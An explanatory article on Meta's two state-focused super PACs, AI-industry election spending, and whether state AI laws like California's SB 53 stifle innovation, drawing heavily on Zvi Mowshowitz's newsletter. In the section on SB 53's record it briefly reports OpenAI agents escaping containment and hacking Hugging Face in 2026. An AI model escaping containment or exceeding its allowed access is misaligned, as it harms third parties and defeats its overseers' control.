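# Zvi Mowshowitz on Meta's super PACs and state AI regulation

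## What are Meta's two super PACs, and who is Zvi Mowshowitz?

In August and September 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up two political committees to help elect state politicians who oppose strict rules on artificial intelligence. Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California works in that state's races, and the American Technology Excellence Project works in state races across the country. Both are super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Meta says it is spending the money because badly drafted state laws hold back innovation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, disputes that claim and has criticised the AI industry's election spending more generally.

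### The rules for super PACs

PAC stands for political action committee. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court ruled in January, in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, that corporations may spend unlimited treasury money on elections if they act independently of the candidates. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces them to that ruling, a follow-up case called *SpeechNow* and later decisions by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates federal campaigns. According to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, a super PAC may take unlimited money from individuals, companies, unions and other committees, but none from foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks or federally chartered corporations.

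Super PACs spend the money on independent expenditures, which are advertisements, mailings or phone calls that openly urge people to vote for or against a named candidate. According to an archived FEC page, *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers*, these cannot be made "in concert or cooperation with" the candidate, or at the candidate's suggestion. A federal super PAC must also report its donors to the FEC, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the original source of the money can stay hidden when one organisation gives to another.

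These federal rules cover races for Congress and the presidency. State law covers elections for governor and state legislatures, and a committee active only in those elections answers to state regulators. California's rules are similar to the federal ones. They set low limits on direct contributions: $5,900 per election to a legislative candidate and $39,200 to a candidate for governor, according to Ballotpedia's *Campaign finance in California*. A company that gave the maximum to one candidate in each of the 100 legislative races of 2026, in both the primary and the general election, would spend about $1.2 million. Independent spending has no limit. It exceeded $80.6 million in California's 2014 election cycle, eight times the 2002 level, according to the state's campaign regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC, 2015).

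The spending is therefore allowed only if it is independent of the candidate. If a candidate asks for an advertisement or helps to plan it, the FPPC's *Committee Qualification* treats the payment as a contribution, and a super PAC may not contribute to California candidates. The regulator can also infer coordination from circumstances. *California Cracks Down on Coordination Through New Rules*, a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, describes a presumption of coordination when the spender relied on information it had received, directly or indirectly, about a campaign's "needs or plans", such as its polling.

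Where a committee discloses its money depends partly on whether it is a state or federal committee. Under the FPPC's *Campaign Rules*, a body that receives $2,000 or more in a year for political purposes becomes a "recipient committee" and must file public statements of its receipts and spending with California authorities. A committee that works in several states has to follow each state's rules, so no single set of filings necessarily shows everything it does.

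### Why the states

In 2025 Congress had passed no general law on AI, and state legislatures were writing their own. Technology companies first tried to stop them through Congress. The House passed a version of that year's Republican budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. This was a form of preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. Later Senate drafts would have required states to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted their share of a $42 billion broadband programme. The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

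Early on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, that struck the moratorium from the bill. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and think tanks on both the left and right had opposed the moratorium, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee release written from Cantwell's side.

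The margin probably overstates the opposition. In *AI #123*, written that week, Mowshowitz said the moratorium had come "dangerously close to passing". Blackburn had struck a compromise and then backed out. By his account, senators moved quickly once a majority against the moratorium was in sight, and party leaders then pushed for a near-unanimous vote to hide the split. If he is right, many of the 99 senators who voted against the moratorium would have voted for it a few days earlier, and the companies had reason to think another federal attempt might succeed.

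In the meantime, the state laws stayed in place. Lobbyists had succeeded in blocking bills in Washington partly because Congress passes so few. State legislatures pass bills much more readily, as Axios observed in *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation*, so lobbying to block them works less well there. Another way to influence state legislation is to help elect the legislators.

California was the obvious place for Meta to begin. The state's legislature considered more than 50 AI bills in 2025, and the state enacted 42 AI laws between 2015 and 2024, more than any other state, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta launches super PAC focused on AI-friendly candidates*. Much of the industry is also headquartered there. Nguyen (2025) argued in The Verge's *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals* that as long as Congress does nothing, California's rules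 in effect set the standard for AI companies everywhere.

### The two committees

Meta announced the super PAC Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California in late August 2025 and promised it an initial "tens of millions" of dollars. Its principal officers are two of Meta's vice presidents for public policy, Brian Rice and Greg Maurer. It is meant to back candidates of either party who want to keep California at the front of the technology industry. Rice told the Washington Examiner that state regulation "could stifle innovation", hold up work on AI and make California lose its lead in technology.

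The announcement came as the legislature was finishing its session and about to send bills to Governor Gavin Newsom to sign or veto. One of them was SB 53, which would require developers of the largest AI models to publish their safety plans. Newsom could not run again in 2026, so the governorship would also be open. Sacha Haworth, director of the nonprofit Tech Oversight Project, told Nguyen that the announcement "was designed for maximum intimidation." That is an opponent's interpretation of Meta's motives, and the timing alone cannot confirm it, because a committee preparing for the 2026 elections would have had to start around then anyway.

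The American Technology Excellence Project followed on 23 September. For this PAC, Meta hired outsiders from both parties: Brian Baker, a veteran Republican operative, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm. Meta again spoke of investing "tens of millions". Its spokesperson, Rachel Holland, told Axios that the PAC would fight poorly drafted state technology bills because they could hurt the United States in its AI race with China. She counted 1,100 such bills that year. Rice argued that a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" across the states burdens AI development. Meta would not yet say which states it would target.

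Both committees are concerned with more than AI. Holland listed three aims for the national one: to defend American technology companies, to advocate for progress in AI, and to put parents in charge of how their children experience apps and AI. Fox Business reported in *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates* that the California committee has much the same aims. The third aim concerns social media at least as much as AI, and it came when Meta faced reports that it had suppressed research on children's safety online. A candidate could therefore please or displease Meta for reasons that have little to do with AI models.

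### One company's money

Corporations often give to super PACs, but the campaign finance specialists Nguyen consulted said it was "exceedingly rare" for a company to create its own, especially when one person controls the company. Airbnb set up a super PAC for New York City's 2025 mayoral election, and Uber has several, including one in California. Meta cited both companies when it told Fox Business that its committee was in line with what others were doing. Nguyen answered that neither company has nearly as much money as Meta, and neither was operating among so many potential competitors.

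The control comes from Meta's shares. Ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten, and Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, owns nearly all of Class B. That gives him about 61 percent of the votes with about 14 percent of the economic interest, according to Frerichs (2026), in *Notice of Exempt Solicitation*, a letter to fellow shareholders from the Illinois state treasurer. Frerichs estimates that most Class A shares backed several proposals at the 2024 and 2025 annual meetings, among them a phase-out of the two-class structure and a report on child safety. None of them passed. (The estimate assumes that Zuckerberg voted every Class B share as management recommended.)

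Rick Hasen, an election law professor at UCLA, pointed out that Zuckerberg could have paid for the super PAC personally, as Elon Musk did in 2024 when he spent more than $235 million of his own money on Republican candidates. Because Meta is the donor, other investors bear roughly 86 cents of every dollar. The cost to them is tiny, since $50 million would be about 0.06 percent of the $83.28 billion in operating income that Meta reported for 2025. Hasen's point is more about power than cost, because shareholders who dislike the politics cannot outvote Zuckerberg. Meta's board defends the share structure on general grounds. Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) says the structure lets management concentrate on the long term and notes that every director except Zuckerberg is independent.

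It is less clear how far Zuckerberg directs the committees. When the California committee was new, Meta told Nguyen that it had not yet decided who would have the final say over which candidates to support, or whether Facebook and Instagram would promote them. Hasen was confident only that the committee would not exist if Zuckerberg did not want it.

Leading the Future, the other large pro-AI super PAC of that summer, has a more typical structure. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million…*). It works in federal and state races, starting with New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. It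 is modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which in 2024 helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, also works for Fairshake.

Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center suggested to Nguyen that if Meta took on partners, it would lose the freedom to back candidates those partners could not accept. In principle, Meta's committees could even attack a politician who supports AI but favours a competitor's interests, for instance on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Others suggested that Meta's rivals may not have wanted it in their coalition, because Zuckerberg had spent months trying to hire away their researchers. Nobody quoted on the point had direct knowledge, and Leading the Future did not respond when Nguyen asked whether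 it had invited Meta. The two camps are connected through Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, who has sat on Meta's board since 2008.

### Zvi Mowshowitz

Mowshowitz is an American writer and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering who has also worked at the trading firm Jane Street. His newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, usually publishes five posts a week. One is a long numbered round-up of AI news, with a recurring policy section called "The Quest for Sane Regulations". He now considers himself a journalist, though he warns readers that he writes fast, cannot check every fact and often corrects posts after publication. He takes more care with legislation, reading bills in full and writing up what each would do, a habit he calls "RTFB", for "Read the Bill". *Guide to SB 1047* does this for the stricter California AI safety bill that Newsom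 vetoed in 2024, and *RTFB* does it for New York's RAISE Act. In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, the blogger Scott Alexander described coming to SB 1047 as a sceptic and concluding, based on Mowshowitz's reading, that it was a pretty good bill which its opponents had misrepresented. Mowshowitz generally opposes regulation, and in *AI #123* he offered to support anyone who wanted to abolish occupational licensing for lawyers and accountants. He makes an exception for advanced AI because he thinks it could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and he judges AI bills largely by whether they reduce that risk.

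## What did Mowshowitz say about the money?

Mowshowitz wrote a lot about AI money in politics in the autumn of 2025, but hardly any of it was about Meta. Most of it was about Leading the Future, a separate super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

### What he said about Meta

Mowshowitz does not name either of Meta's committees in the policy sections of six issues of his newsletter published between 29 August and 23 October. *AI #131 Part 2* (29 August) covers the launch of Leading the Future, and *AI #139* (23 October) returns to industry money in general. The policy sections of *AI #132 Part 2* (early September), *AI #133* (11 September) and *AI #136* (2 October) do not mention super PACs, although the last of these appeared after Meta announced the American Technology Excellence Project on 23 September. He published other issues in those months, so he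 may have discussed the committees elsewhere.

Mowshowitz ties Meta to super PAC money in only one passage, in *AI #134* (18 September), and that passage contains a mistake. Summarising Daniel Eth, who writes about AI policy, he wrote that an AI industry "led by a16z, Meta and OpenAI's Greg Brockman" was using Leading the Future to copy the cryptocurrency industry's election tactics. Meta was not among the founders of Leading the Future. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (2025) counted three new super PACs, two funded by Meta and one by the wider industry. Because the sentence is a paraphrase, it is unclear whether Eth or Mowshowitz made the mistake.

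In the same issue, Mowshowitz was friendlier to Meta when he discussed SB 53, which California's legislature had just passed. He wrote that Meta "hasn't endorsed the bill, but they have essentially given the green light", and quoted Meta spokesperson Jim Cullinan, who called the bill a step towards balanced regulation, with "areas for improvement". He was harsher on OpenAI, calling its rhetoric against the bill "terrible and in bad faith". Earlier that month, in a passage on corporate governance, he had noted that Zuckerberg alone controls Meta.

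Mowshowitz argued against political spending by Leading the Future and by the industry in general. Parts of his argument would apply to any large single-cause fund, including Meta's, but he did not apply it to Meta's committees in these issues.

### How a fund can have influence without spending much

Mowshowitz makes this argument in pieces, which this paragraph puts in order. Suppose a fund announces that it has $100 million to spend on elections and opposes strict AI laws. A legislator is thinking of sponsoring such a law. If she drops it, the fund may buy advertisements that support her, and its wealthy backers may donate directly to her campaign, up to the legal limit. If she goes ahead, the fund may spend millions against her. Few of her voters follow AI policy, so she would lose almost no votes by dropping the bill, and she drops it. The fund still has its $100 million, and the next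 legislator faces the same choice. The fund only has to attack someone now and then to keep the threat believable.

The closest thing to direct evidence in these issues comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI #131 Part 2* quotes his account of a conversation with a congressional staffer a few months earlier. The staffer put a16z's lobbying spending at around $100 million, and said this was enough to make nearly every politician expect to bring in far more money by doing "what a16z wants". By the staffer's account, a good number of them had gone on to do it. This is weak evidence, because the staffer is anonymous and Kokotajlo was speaking from memory and named no politician who changed a vote. It also concerns politicians' hope of raising money more than their fear of being attacked. Still, it is relevant because deterrence depends on what politicians believe, and the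 staffer was describing the beliefs of politicians he or she works among.

Mowshowitz wrote that with Leading the Future, "we can double that." He accused its funders of buying the government, "or at least quite a lot of influence on it", and added that he was struck less by everyone having a price than by the fact that "the price is so cheap". He has a point about the price, since investors valued OpenAI alone at about $500 billion that October, roughly five thousand times the $100 million Leading the Future started with.

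But the low price can also count against his argument. If $100 million reliably bought policy worth many billions, companies should have spent far more, far sooner, and the fact that they didn't suggests they doubted the return. Mowshowitz could answer that nobody had tried it on this scale until recently. *AI #134* relays a similar account from Eth, in which the crypto industry was the first to put more than $100 million into a super PAC for a cause that few voters cared about.

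Mowshowitz's argument depends on few voters caring about AI. Once the public starts to care, a legislator who obeys the fund will lose votes, and he expects that money will then "stop working", even if the other side has no similar sum. He thought this would probably take a few years, which "could be too late". By October he was quoting Republican politicians such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis, who had begun to attack OpenAI in public.

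Eth had made a stronger prediction, that the money would for now stop all talk in Congress of acting against the industry, but it quickly proved wrong. Two weeks later *AI #136* reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced an Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Mowshowitz called "Serious Business", and that Newsom had signed SB 53. Introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, and Newsom could not run for governor again, so neither event refutes the milder claim that money makes most legislators cautious.

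### The crypto precedent

The model for this spending is Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that helped unseat Sherrod Brown in 2024. According to Eth, people now see Congress as essentially captured by crypto interests. Scott Alexander reached a similar view in his essay *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* after talking to political consultants in Silicon Valley. He wrote that Marc Andreessen had tried this in 2024, that it "basically worked", and that the second attempt, on AI, would probably work too. Mowshowitz was harsher in *AI #139*, writing that the crypto money had been there to "bully everyone into submission".

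Alexander also suggests why such a fund might matter more than its size implies. Partisan super PACs have plenty of money, but he thinks they distort policy very little. A Democratic committee wants Democrats to win, so it pushes them towards positions that already appeal to voters. The main exception before Andreessen was AIPAC, a single-issue pro-Israel group that Alexander considers far more effective than its peers. A Democratic committee won't punish a Democrat for annoying the crypto industry, but a fund that cares only about crypto can attack that Democrat and support another one in the next district.

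It is harder to say how much Fairshake achieved. Brown might have lost anyway, because he was a Democrat defending a seat in Ohio, which Donald Trump carried easily that year. Congress may also have warmed to crypto because Trump did. And consultants have an interest in saying that campaign spending works, because they make their living from it. But Fairshake's money can deter other senators as long as they think it decided the Ohio race, whether or not it did.

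### The "sensible guardrails" claim

Mowshowitz did not believe Leading the Future when it said at its launch that it wanted sensible guardrails and was not seeking total deregulation. The Wall Street Journal had reported that many technology executives feared Congress would fail to pass AI rules and leave them with a patchwork of state laws. He took this to mean that they wanted preemption rather than federal rules. He challenged anyone who disagreed to name a reasonable AI law that any of the funders had backed, or had even "said a kind word about".

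The challenge is fair, since a single example would meet it, but failing to meet it doesn't prove bad faith. A person can want good AI laws in principle and dislike every bill so far. Mowshowitz himself dislikes many of them, and in the same issue he calls the approach of Colorado and the European Union, which regulates particular uses of AI, "quite terrible". He can still fairly say that the funders had given nobody a reason to believe them.

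Meta could have answered Mowshowitz's question by pointing to Cullinan's favorable comment about SB 53. The comment came late, after the bill had passed both houses but before Newsom had decided whether to sign it, and Meta had just set up a super PAC for California's elections. Mowshowitz had directed his question at the people behind Leading the Future, and Cullinan was not speaking for them.

He had better evidence of insincerity in a different case. Before the final vote on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, complaining that it covered only "large developers" and left out smaller ones whose models might also cause a catastrophe. In *AI #134* Mowshowitz asked whether they would really have preferred lower thresholds that covered more companies, which seems very unlikely. However, the letter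 is not evidence of what Leading the Future's donors believe.

### Setting up a fund on the other side

By October Mowshowitz was considering what opponents could do. Alexander had suggested that they coordinate "hard money", meaning direct donations to candidates. *AI #139* also raises the possibility of an opposing super PAC. AI companies, large technology firms and venture capitalists can outspend almost anyone, but Mowshowitz argued that a smaller fund need not match them, because money in any one race has "rapidly diminishing marginal returns". An unopposed fund of $200 million is a serious danger to anyone it targets. But if the industry has $1 billion and its opponents have $200 million, he said, the opponents can mostly neutralise an attack on any given target.

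In an invented example, a candidate will win by 3 points if no outside group gets involved. The first $5 million that either side spends moves the margin by 5 points. The next $20 million moves it by only 2 more, because by then voters have seen the advertisements many times.

| Spent against the candidate | Spent in defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Wins by 3 |
| $5 million | Nothing | Loses by 2 |
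| $25 million | Nothing | Loses by 4 |
| $25 million | $5 million | Wins by 1 |

In the last row, the attackers outspend the defenders five to one and still lose. With these numbers, $1 billion pays for 40 attacks of $25 million each, and $200 million pays for a defence in all 40 races.

The result changes if the larger fund spreads its money out. It could make 200 attacks of $5 million, and the smaller fund could answer only 40 of them, leaving 160 candidates each 5 points worse off. Mowshowitz assumes instead that the industry would attack a few targets hard and otherwise follow the usual PAC practice of "playing nice". His whole argument depends on this assumption about the industry's strategy, which is plausible because a fund that attacked 200 politicians at once would make many enemies. He also gives no data on how quickly the returns fall, and his example assumes that a dollar of defence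 does as much as a dollar of attack.

Leading the Future's early conduct fits the assumption reasonably well. It targeted Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. According to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*, it had spent more than $1 million against him since November, and its advertisements ran so often that he saw them on the television in his local deli. The spending was about one percent of the sum it launched with. Bores had raised $1.2 million in the first 15 hours of his campaign.

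Few candidates can raise money like that, and direct donations to candidates, known as hard money, usually fall well short of what super PACs spend. A reader's comment on Transformer later compared $880,000 in direct donations with $25 million in super PAC spending on races related to AI. The donations would have to be about 28 times as effective per dollar to match that spending. This favours Mowshowitz's proposal over Alexander's, at least as a way of countering a super PAC.

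Mowshowitz thought the money for an opposing fund could come from early employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who would soon be able to sell their shares. He also wondered about similar super PACs for PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV abroad, and for building more housing. So he objects to what this industry wants from politicians and to the lack of anyone pushing back, but not, in principle, to using a large fund to push politicians on an issue that voters ignore.

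### Replies to Mowshowitz

The funders' simplest defence is that they are exercising a legal right to political speech. Meta openly describes its two committees on its website as a way to elect state candidates who share its policy priorities, and says it supports politicians whose positions are "consistent with Meta's public policy views and business interests". A company that will have to comply with a law has something to tell voters about it, and the voters still decide.

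Mowshowitz more or less concedes that the spending is legal. He wrote that the funders were buying influence "perhaps legally", because "this is our system". Free speech is a good defence of the advertisements themselves, but a weaker defence of the influence he describes. That influence is greatest when a legislator gives way early, so that no advertisement runs and voters hear nothing from either side.

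A second defence is that the industry's critics have rich donors too. The two leaders of Leading the Future said at its launch that a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down. This was hard to believe in August 2025. *AI #131 Part 2* quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who expected the new fund alone to equal a large part of all non-profit money in AI policy.

Within months, something close to Mowshowitz's opposing fund existed. Schleifer (2026) reported in *Powerful A.I. Super PACs Duel Over U.S. Midterm Elections* that Leading the Future faced Public First, a super PAC with ties to Anthropic, in the 2026 campaign. However, Schleifer called the contest a proxy war between OpenAI and Anthropic, so much of the money on both sides came from people with a stake in an AI company.

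Mowshowitz also takes part in the politics he writes about. *AI #139* calls Bores "a righteous dude" and gives readers a donation link. Bores was running in Mowshowitz's own district, and Mowshowitz strongly supported the RAISE Act. He argued that a good bill needs a champion in each chamber who will help write it and then fight for it. He also linked, less enthusiastically, to Wiener's campaign for Congress, noting that AI was not among the nine issues the campaign listed. In September he had urged Newsom to sign SB 53 and told Californians how to contact the governor.

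Mowshowitz does all this openly, and he can be fair to the other side, as when he says the best argument against the RAISE Act is that such rules would be better at the federal level. But the people he relies on for his account of the money, Kokotajlo, Eth and Alexander, mostly share his fears about AI, so his claims about the funders' motives deserve somewhat less weight. There is less reason to doubt his account of a legislator's incentives, because those incentives would work the same way for a cause he supports, as his own idea for a housing super PAC implies.

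## Do state AI laws stifle innovation?

Mowshowitz mostly rejects Meta's claim that state AI laws hold back innovation, though he sides with the industry on some kinds of law. The claim involves separate questions about how many state laws there are, what they require, whom they burden, and whether they help China catch up.

### The industry's case

Meta offers little support for the claim that state AI laws stifle innovation beyond its count of 1,100 bills, its complaint about a patchwork of state laws, and the race with China. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, makes the argument at length in his September 2025 House testimony (Frazier, 2025, *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*). So does *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an Andreessen Horowitz paper from the same month (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025).

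Developers spend several months and enormous sums training a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems, and then offer the same model everywhere. Frazier argues that labs cannot afford "50 different training runs", so if one state dictates how to train a model, people in the other 49 get a model built to that state's rules and cannot vote out the legislators responsible. Contradictory rules in California, Colorado and New York could also force labs to change their training schedules, which would delay better tools in medicine and education for everyone. Frazier also says that America's adversaries are bending their own laws to catch up.

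Perault and Ramaswamy worry most about small companies. A large firm has hundreds of lawyers to write safety protocols and handle audits, while a startup may not have one. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which profits fell by 12 percent at small companies and by less than 5 percent at large ones. Open-source developers also cannot keep a model out of New York once they publish it, even if they forbid its use there.

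Both documents would leave states free to police harmful uses of AI, such as fraud, and would have Congress govern how companies develop the models.

### How many laws there are

Meta's number is about right, but it is a count of bills, not laws. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), written for the Consumer Federation of America, used a Vanderbilt University database that listed 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025, of which 219 had become law by 11 August. Many AI bills only set up a task force or allocate money. Another tracker, which lists only bills that would regulate private companies in general, had 56 entries in July, six of which had passed. Of the 219 laws, 62 percent came from states that Trump won in 2024, so Democratic states did not pass most of them.

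Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, surveyed the bills and found "only several dozen" that would truly regulate anything. He called that a lot, but not 1,000. Mowshowitz quoted him in *AI #131 Part 2* and added that there are always "tons of bills", and that the ones that matter both do something and have a chance of passing.

The Federation opposed the federal moratorium. Its count leaves out SB 53 because it ended before California's legislature finished for the year. Even so, 219 laws in about seven months is a lot. Perault and Ramaswamy put the total for all of 2024 at a little over 100, although they may have counted differently. Legislators introduced more bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News.

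The industry also has a good reply to Ball and Mowshowitz. Its argument doesn't depend on there being many state laws, because one strict law in a state as big as California could change what every developer does. What the laws say therefore matters more than how many there are.

### What SB 53 and its successors require

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, thresholds that Master of Something's *The AI Regulation Map* also lists. Those large developers must:

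- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessment;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days;
- give employees a way to report dangers anonymously, without retaliation.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company with the full set of duties, each penalty would be at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Brookings describes the approach as disclosure in place of control. The law does not require California to license models or limit what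 they can do.

Ball's August 2025 summary, which Mowshowitz reprinted, describes a stricter draft that required yearly outside audits from 2030 and notice to the state whenever a model first crossed a dangerous capability threshold. The final law includes neither requirement. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Winshell's later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also narrowed the whistleblower protections.

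Developers disagreed about the bill. Anthropic endorsed it, OpenAI and several business groups opposed it, and Meta gave its mild approval after it passed. Ball had been much more hostile to SB 1047, but he praised SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act for "a measure of legislative restraint". (He has since joined OpenAI.)

The RAISE Act began as a somewhat tougher bill. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went beyond disclosure and required developers to have safeguards against an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a similar law, which passed almost unanimously. The Illinois law also requires an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies.

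### Fifty sets of rules, or one

Frazier's point about 50 training runs is a weak objection to these three laws because they mostly concern plans, reports and audits. It would be a strong objection if they dictated how to train a model. A company can write one safety plan and publish it for all three states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an "emerging consensus" in the state bills on publishing such plans.

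Some differences remain. New York requires companies to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days, and only Illinois requires an auditor. But a company that reports every incident within 72 hours and hires an auditor satisfies all three states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to do roughly this and follow the strictest common standard everywhere. KPMG (2026) suggests that this could create a de facto national standard.

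If developers everywhere follow rules written in California, New York and Illinois, the patchwork argument is weaker, but the complaint about large states is stronger, because people in Ohio live under laws they had no say in. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, made this complaint in September 2025 when he said he did not want California to set the rules for the whole country. Mowshowitz responded in *AI #134* that the White House's alternative, "let them cook", amounted to no rules. That was a reasonable criticism of the White House, but it doesn't answer the complaint, since someone in Ohio could want strict federal rules and still object to living under California's.

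The argument also has a constitutional version. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, courts can strike down a state law that burdens trade between states far more than it benefits the state's own residents. In the closest recent precedent, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cruel conditions, even though most of the affected farmers were outside California. The farmers could change all their operations, set aside part of them to supply California, or stop selling there.

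Perault and Ramaswamy reply that an open-source AI developer has none of these options, because it cannot control where people use its model. Frazier adds that "a pig is a pig", whereas a model trained under one state's rules is a different product. His distinction again depends on the law changing the model itself. Perault and Ramaswamy's point is better, but it applies only to open-source developers large enough for the law to cover.

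### Small companies

Few startups are big enough for SB 53 to affect them much. Hardly any train models with 10^26 operations, and those that do are exempt from most of the law if their revenue is below $500 million. The trade associations that fought the bill complained that it left smaller developers out. The comparison with Europe's privacy law is also loose, since that law covers almost any business that handles personal data, while SB 53 covers a handful of companies.

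The worry about small firms makes more sense for the other laws that Perault and Ramaswamy discuss. Colorado's 2024 AI Act imposed procedures meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and a California proposal, AB 1018, would have required developers to test their systems for unequal effects on different groups. According to a legislative analysis, AB 1018 might cost local government agencies alone hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Unlike SB 53, laws like these can apply to a small company that makes hiring software.

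### What SB 53 has done so far

The law had been in force for only eleven months by December 2026, and there is little evidence about its costs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, describes "striking advances" in mathematics, coding and other areas in the year after the law passed. These advances rule out a dramatic slowdown, but nobody can observe how fast the work would have gone without the law.

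Another reason to expect a small effect is that the big developers were already doing much of what the law requires. In August 2025, before SB 53 passed, Mowshowitz compared xAI's published risk framework unfavourably with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Making these frameworks binding has some cost, because a company can now be fined for ignoring its own plan, but it doesn't have to create the plan from nothing.

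Some evidence from abroad gives the industry more support. According to a June 2026 study listed by GovAI, a research institute, AI companies have sometimes released new models late, or not at all, in the European Union and Britain. Frazier fears this kind of harm. However, Britain never adopted the EU's AI Act, so that law cannot explain the British delays. SB 53 is also much narrower than the European rules.

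The best-known test of SB 53 so far suggests that the law may be too weak. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. California said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is probably because SB 53 requires a loss of control over a model to be reported only if it causes death or injury. Wiener, the bill's author, now says that accepting the narrower law was a mistake.

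Future laws may burden AI companies more than SB 53 has. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes a proposed Assure Act that would also extend the state's rules to more companies. According to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026), the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator want "speed limits" on AI. If such a law worked, it would slow development, because that is its purpose. The question would then be whether the added safety justified the delay, and SB 53's mild record would be little help in answering it.

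### SB 1047 and American open models

Some people think even a failed bill can do damage. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It relied more on legal liability than SB 53 does. Newsom vetoed it in 2024 over concerns that it was too broad and poorly matched to the actual risks, according to the trade association CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025).

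By the summer of 2025, Chinese companies were making better open models than American companies, and Krishnan blamed this partly on past policy that had suppressed American open models. Mowshowitz wondered whether he meant SB 1047, which never became law, and asked, "Is that a joke?" He thought that the French company Mistral and Meta, which makes the open Llama models, had "failed to execute", and that the leading American labs kept their models closed mainly because it was better business.

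The timing supports Mowshowitz. Meta released Llama 3.1, then its largest open model, in July 2024, while SB 1047 was still before the legislature. Its disappointing successor, Llama 4, came out in April 2025, about six months after the veto. A California bill is also unlikely to explain the troubles of a company based in Paris.

Still, a bill can affect plans without passing. A developer that expects to be liable for what others do with its model has a reason to keep its next model closed, and a veto doesn't remove that reason if the bill's author is likely to try again, as Wiener did. Showing that this happened would require an example of a model that a company held back because of the bill. Mowshowitz gives no evidence about what went wrong inside Meta.

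### Losing to China

Mowshowitz sees the China argument as a way to oppose any regulation. When the Wall Street Journal linked the launch of Leading the Future to concerns about China, he replied that those concerns had peaked around January 2025 and that nothing since had justified new alarm except American "self-sabotage" of energy production.

Mowshowitz takes the competition with China seriously. He wants to keep advanced chips out of the country because he thinks a shortage of computing power is the main thing holding Chinese labs back. If he is right, selling them chips would matter far more than a rule about publishing safety plans. China also regulates its own developers. In *AI #139* he relays an account from Brian Tse, who runs the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, that China requires companies to test models before deploying them and to label AI-generated content. SB 53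 does not require developers to wait for approval before deploying a model.

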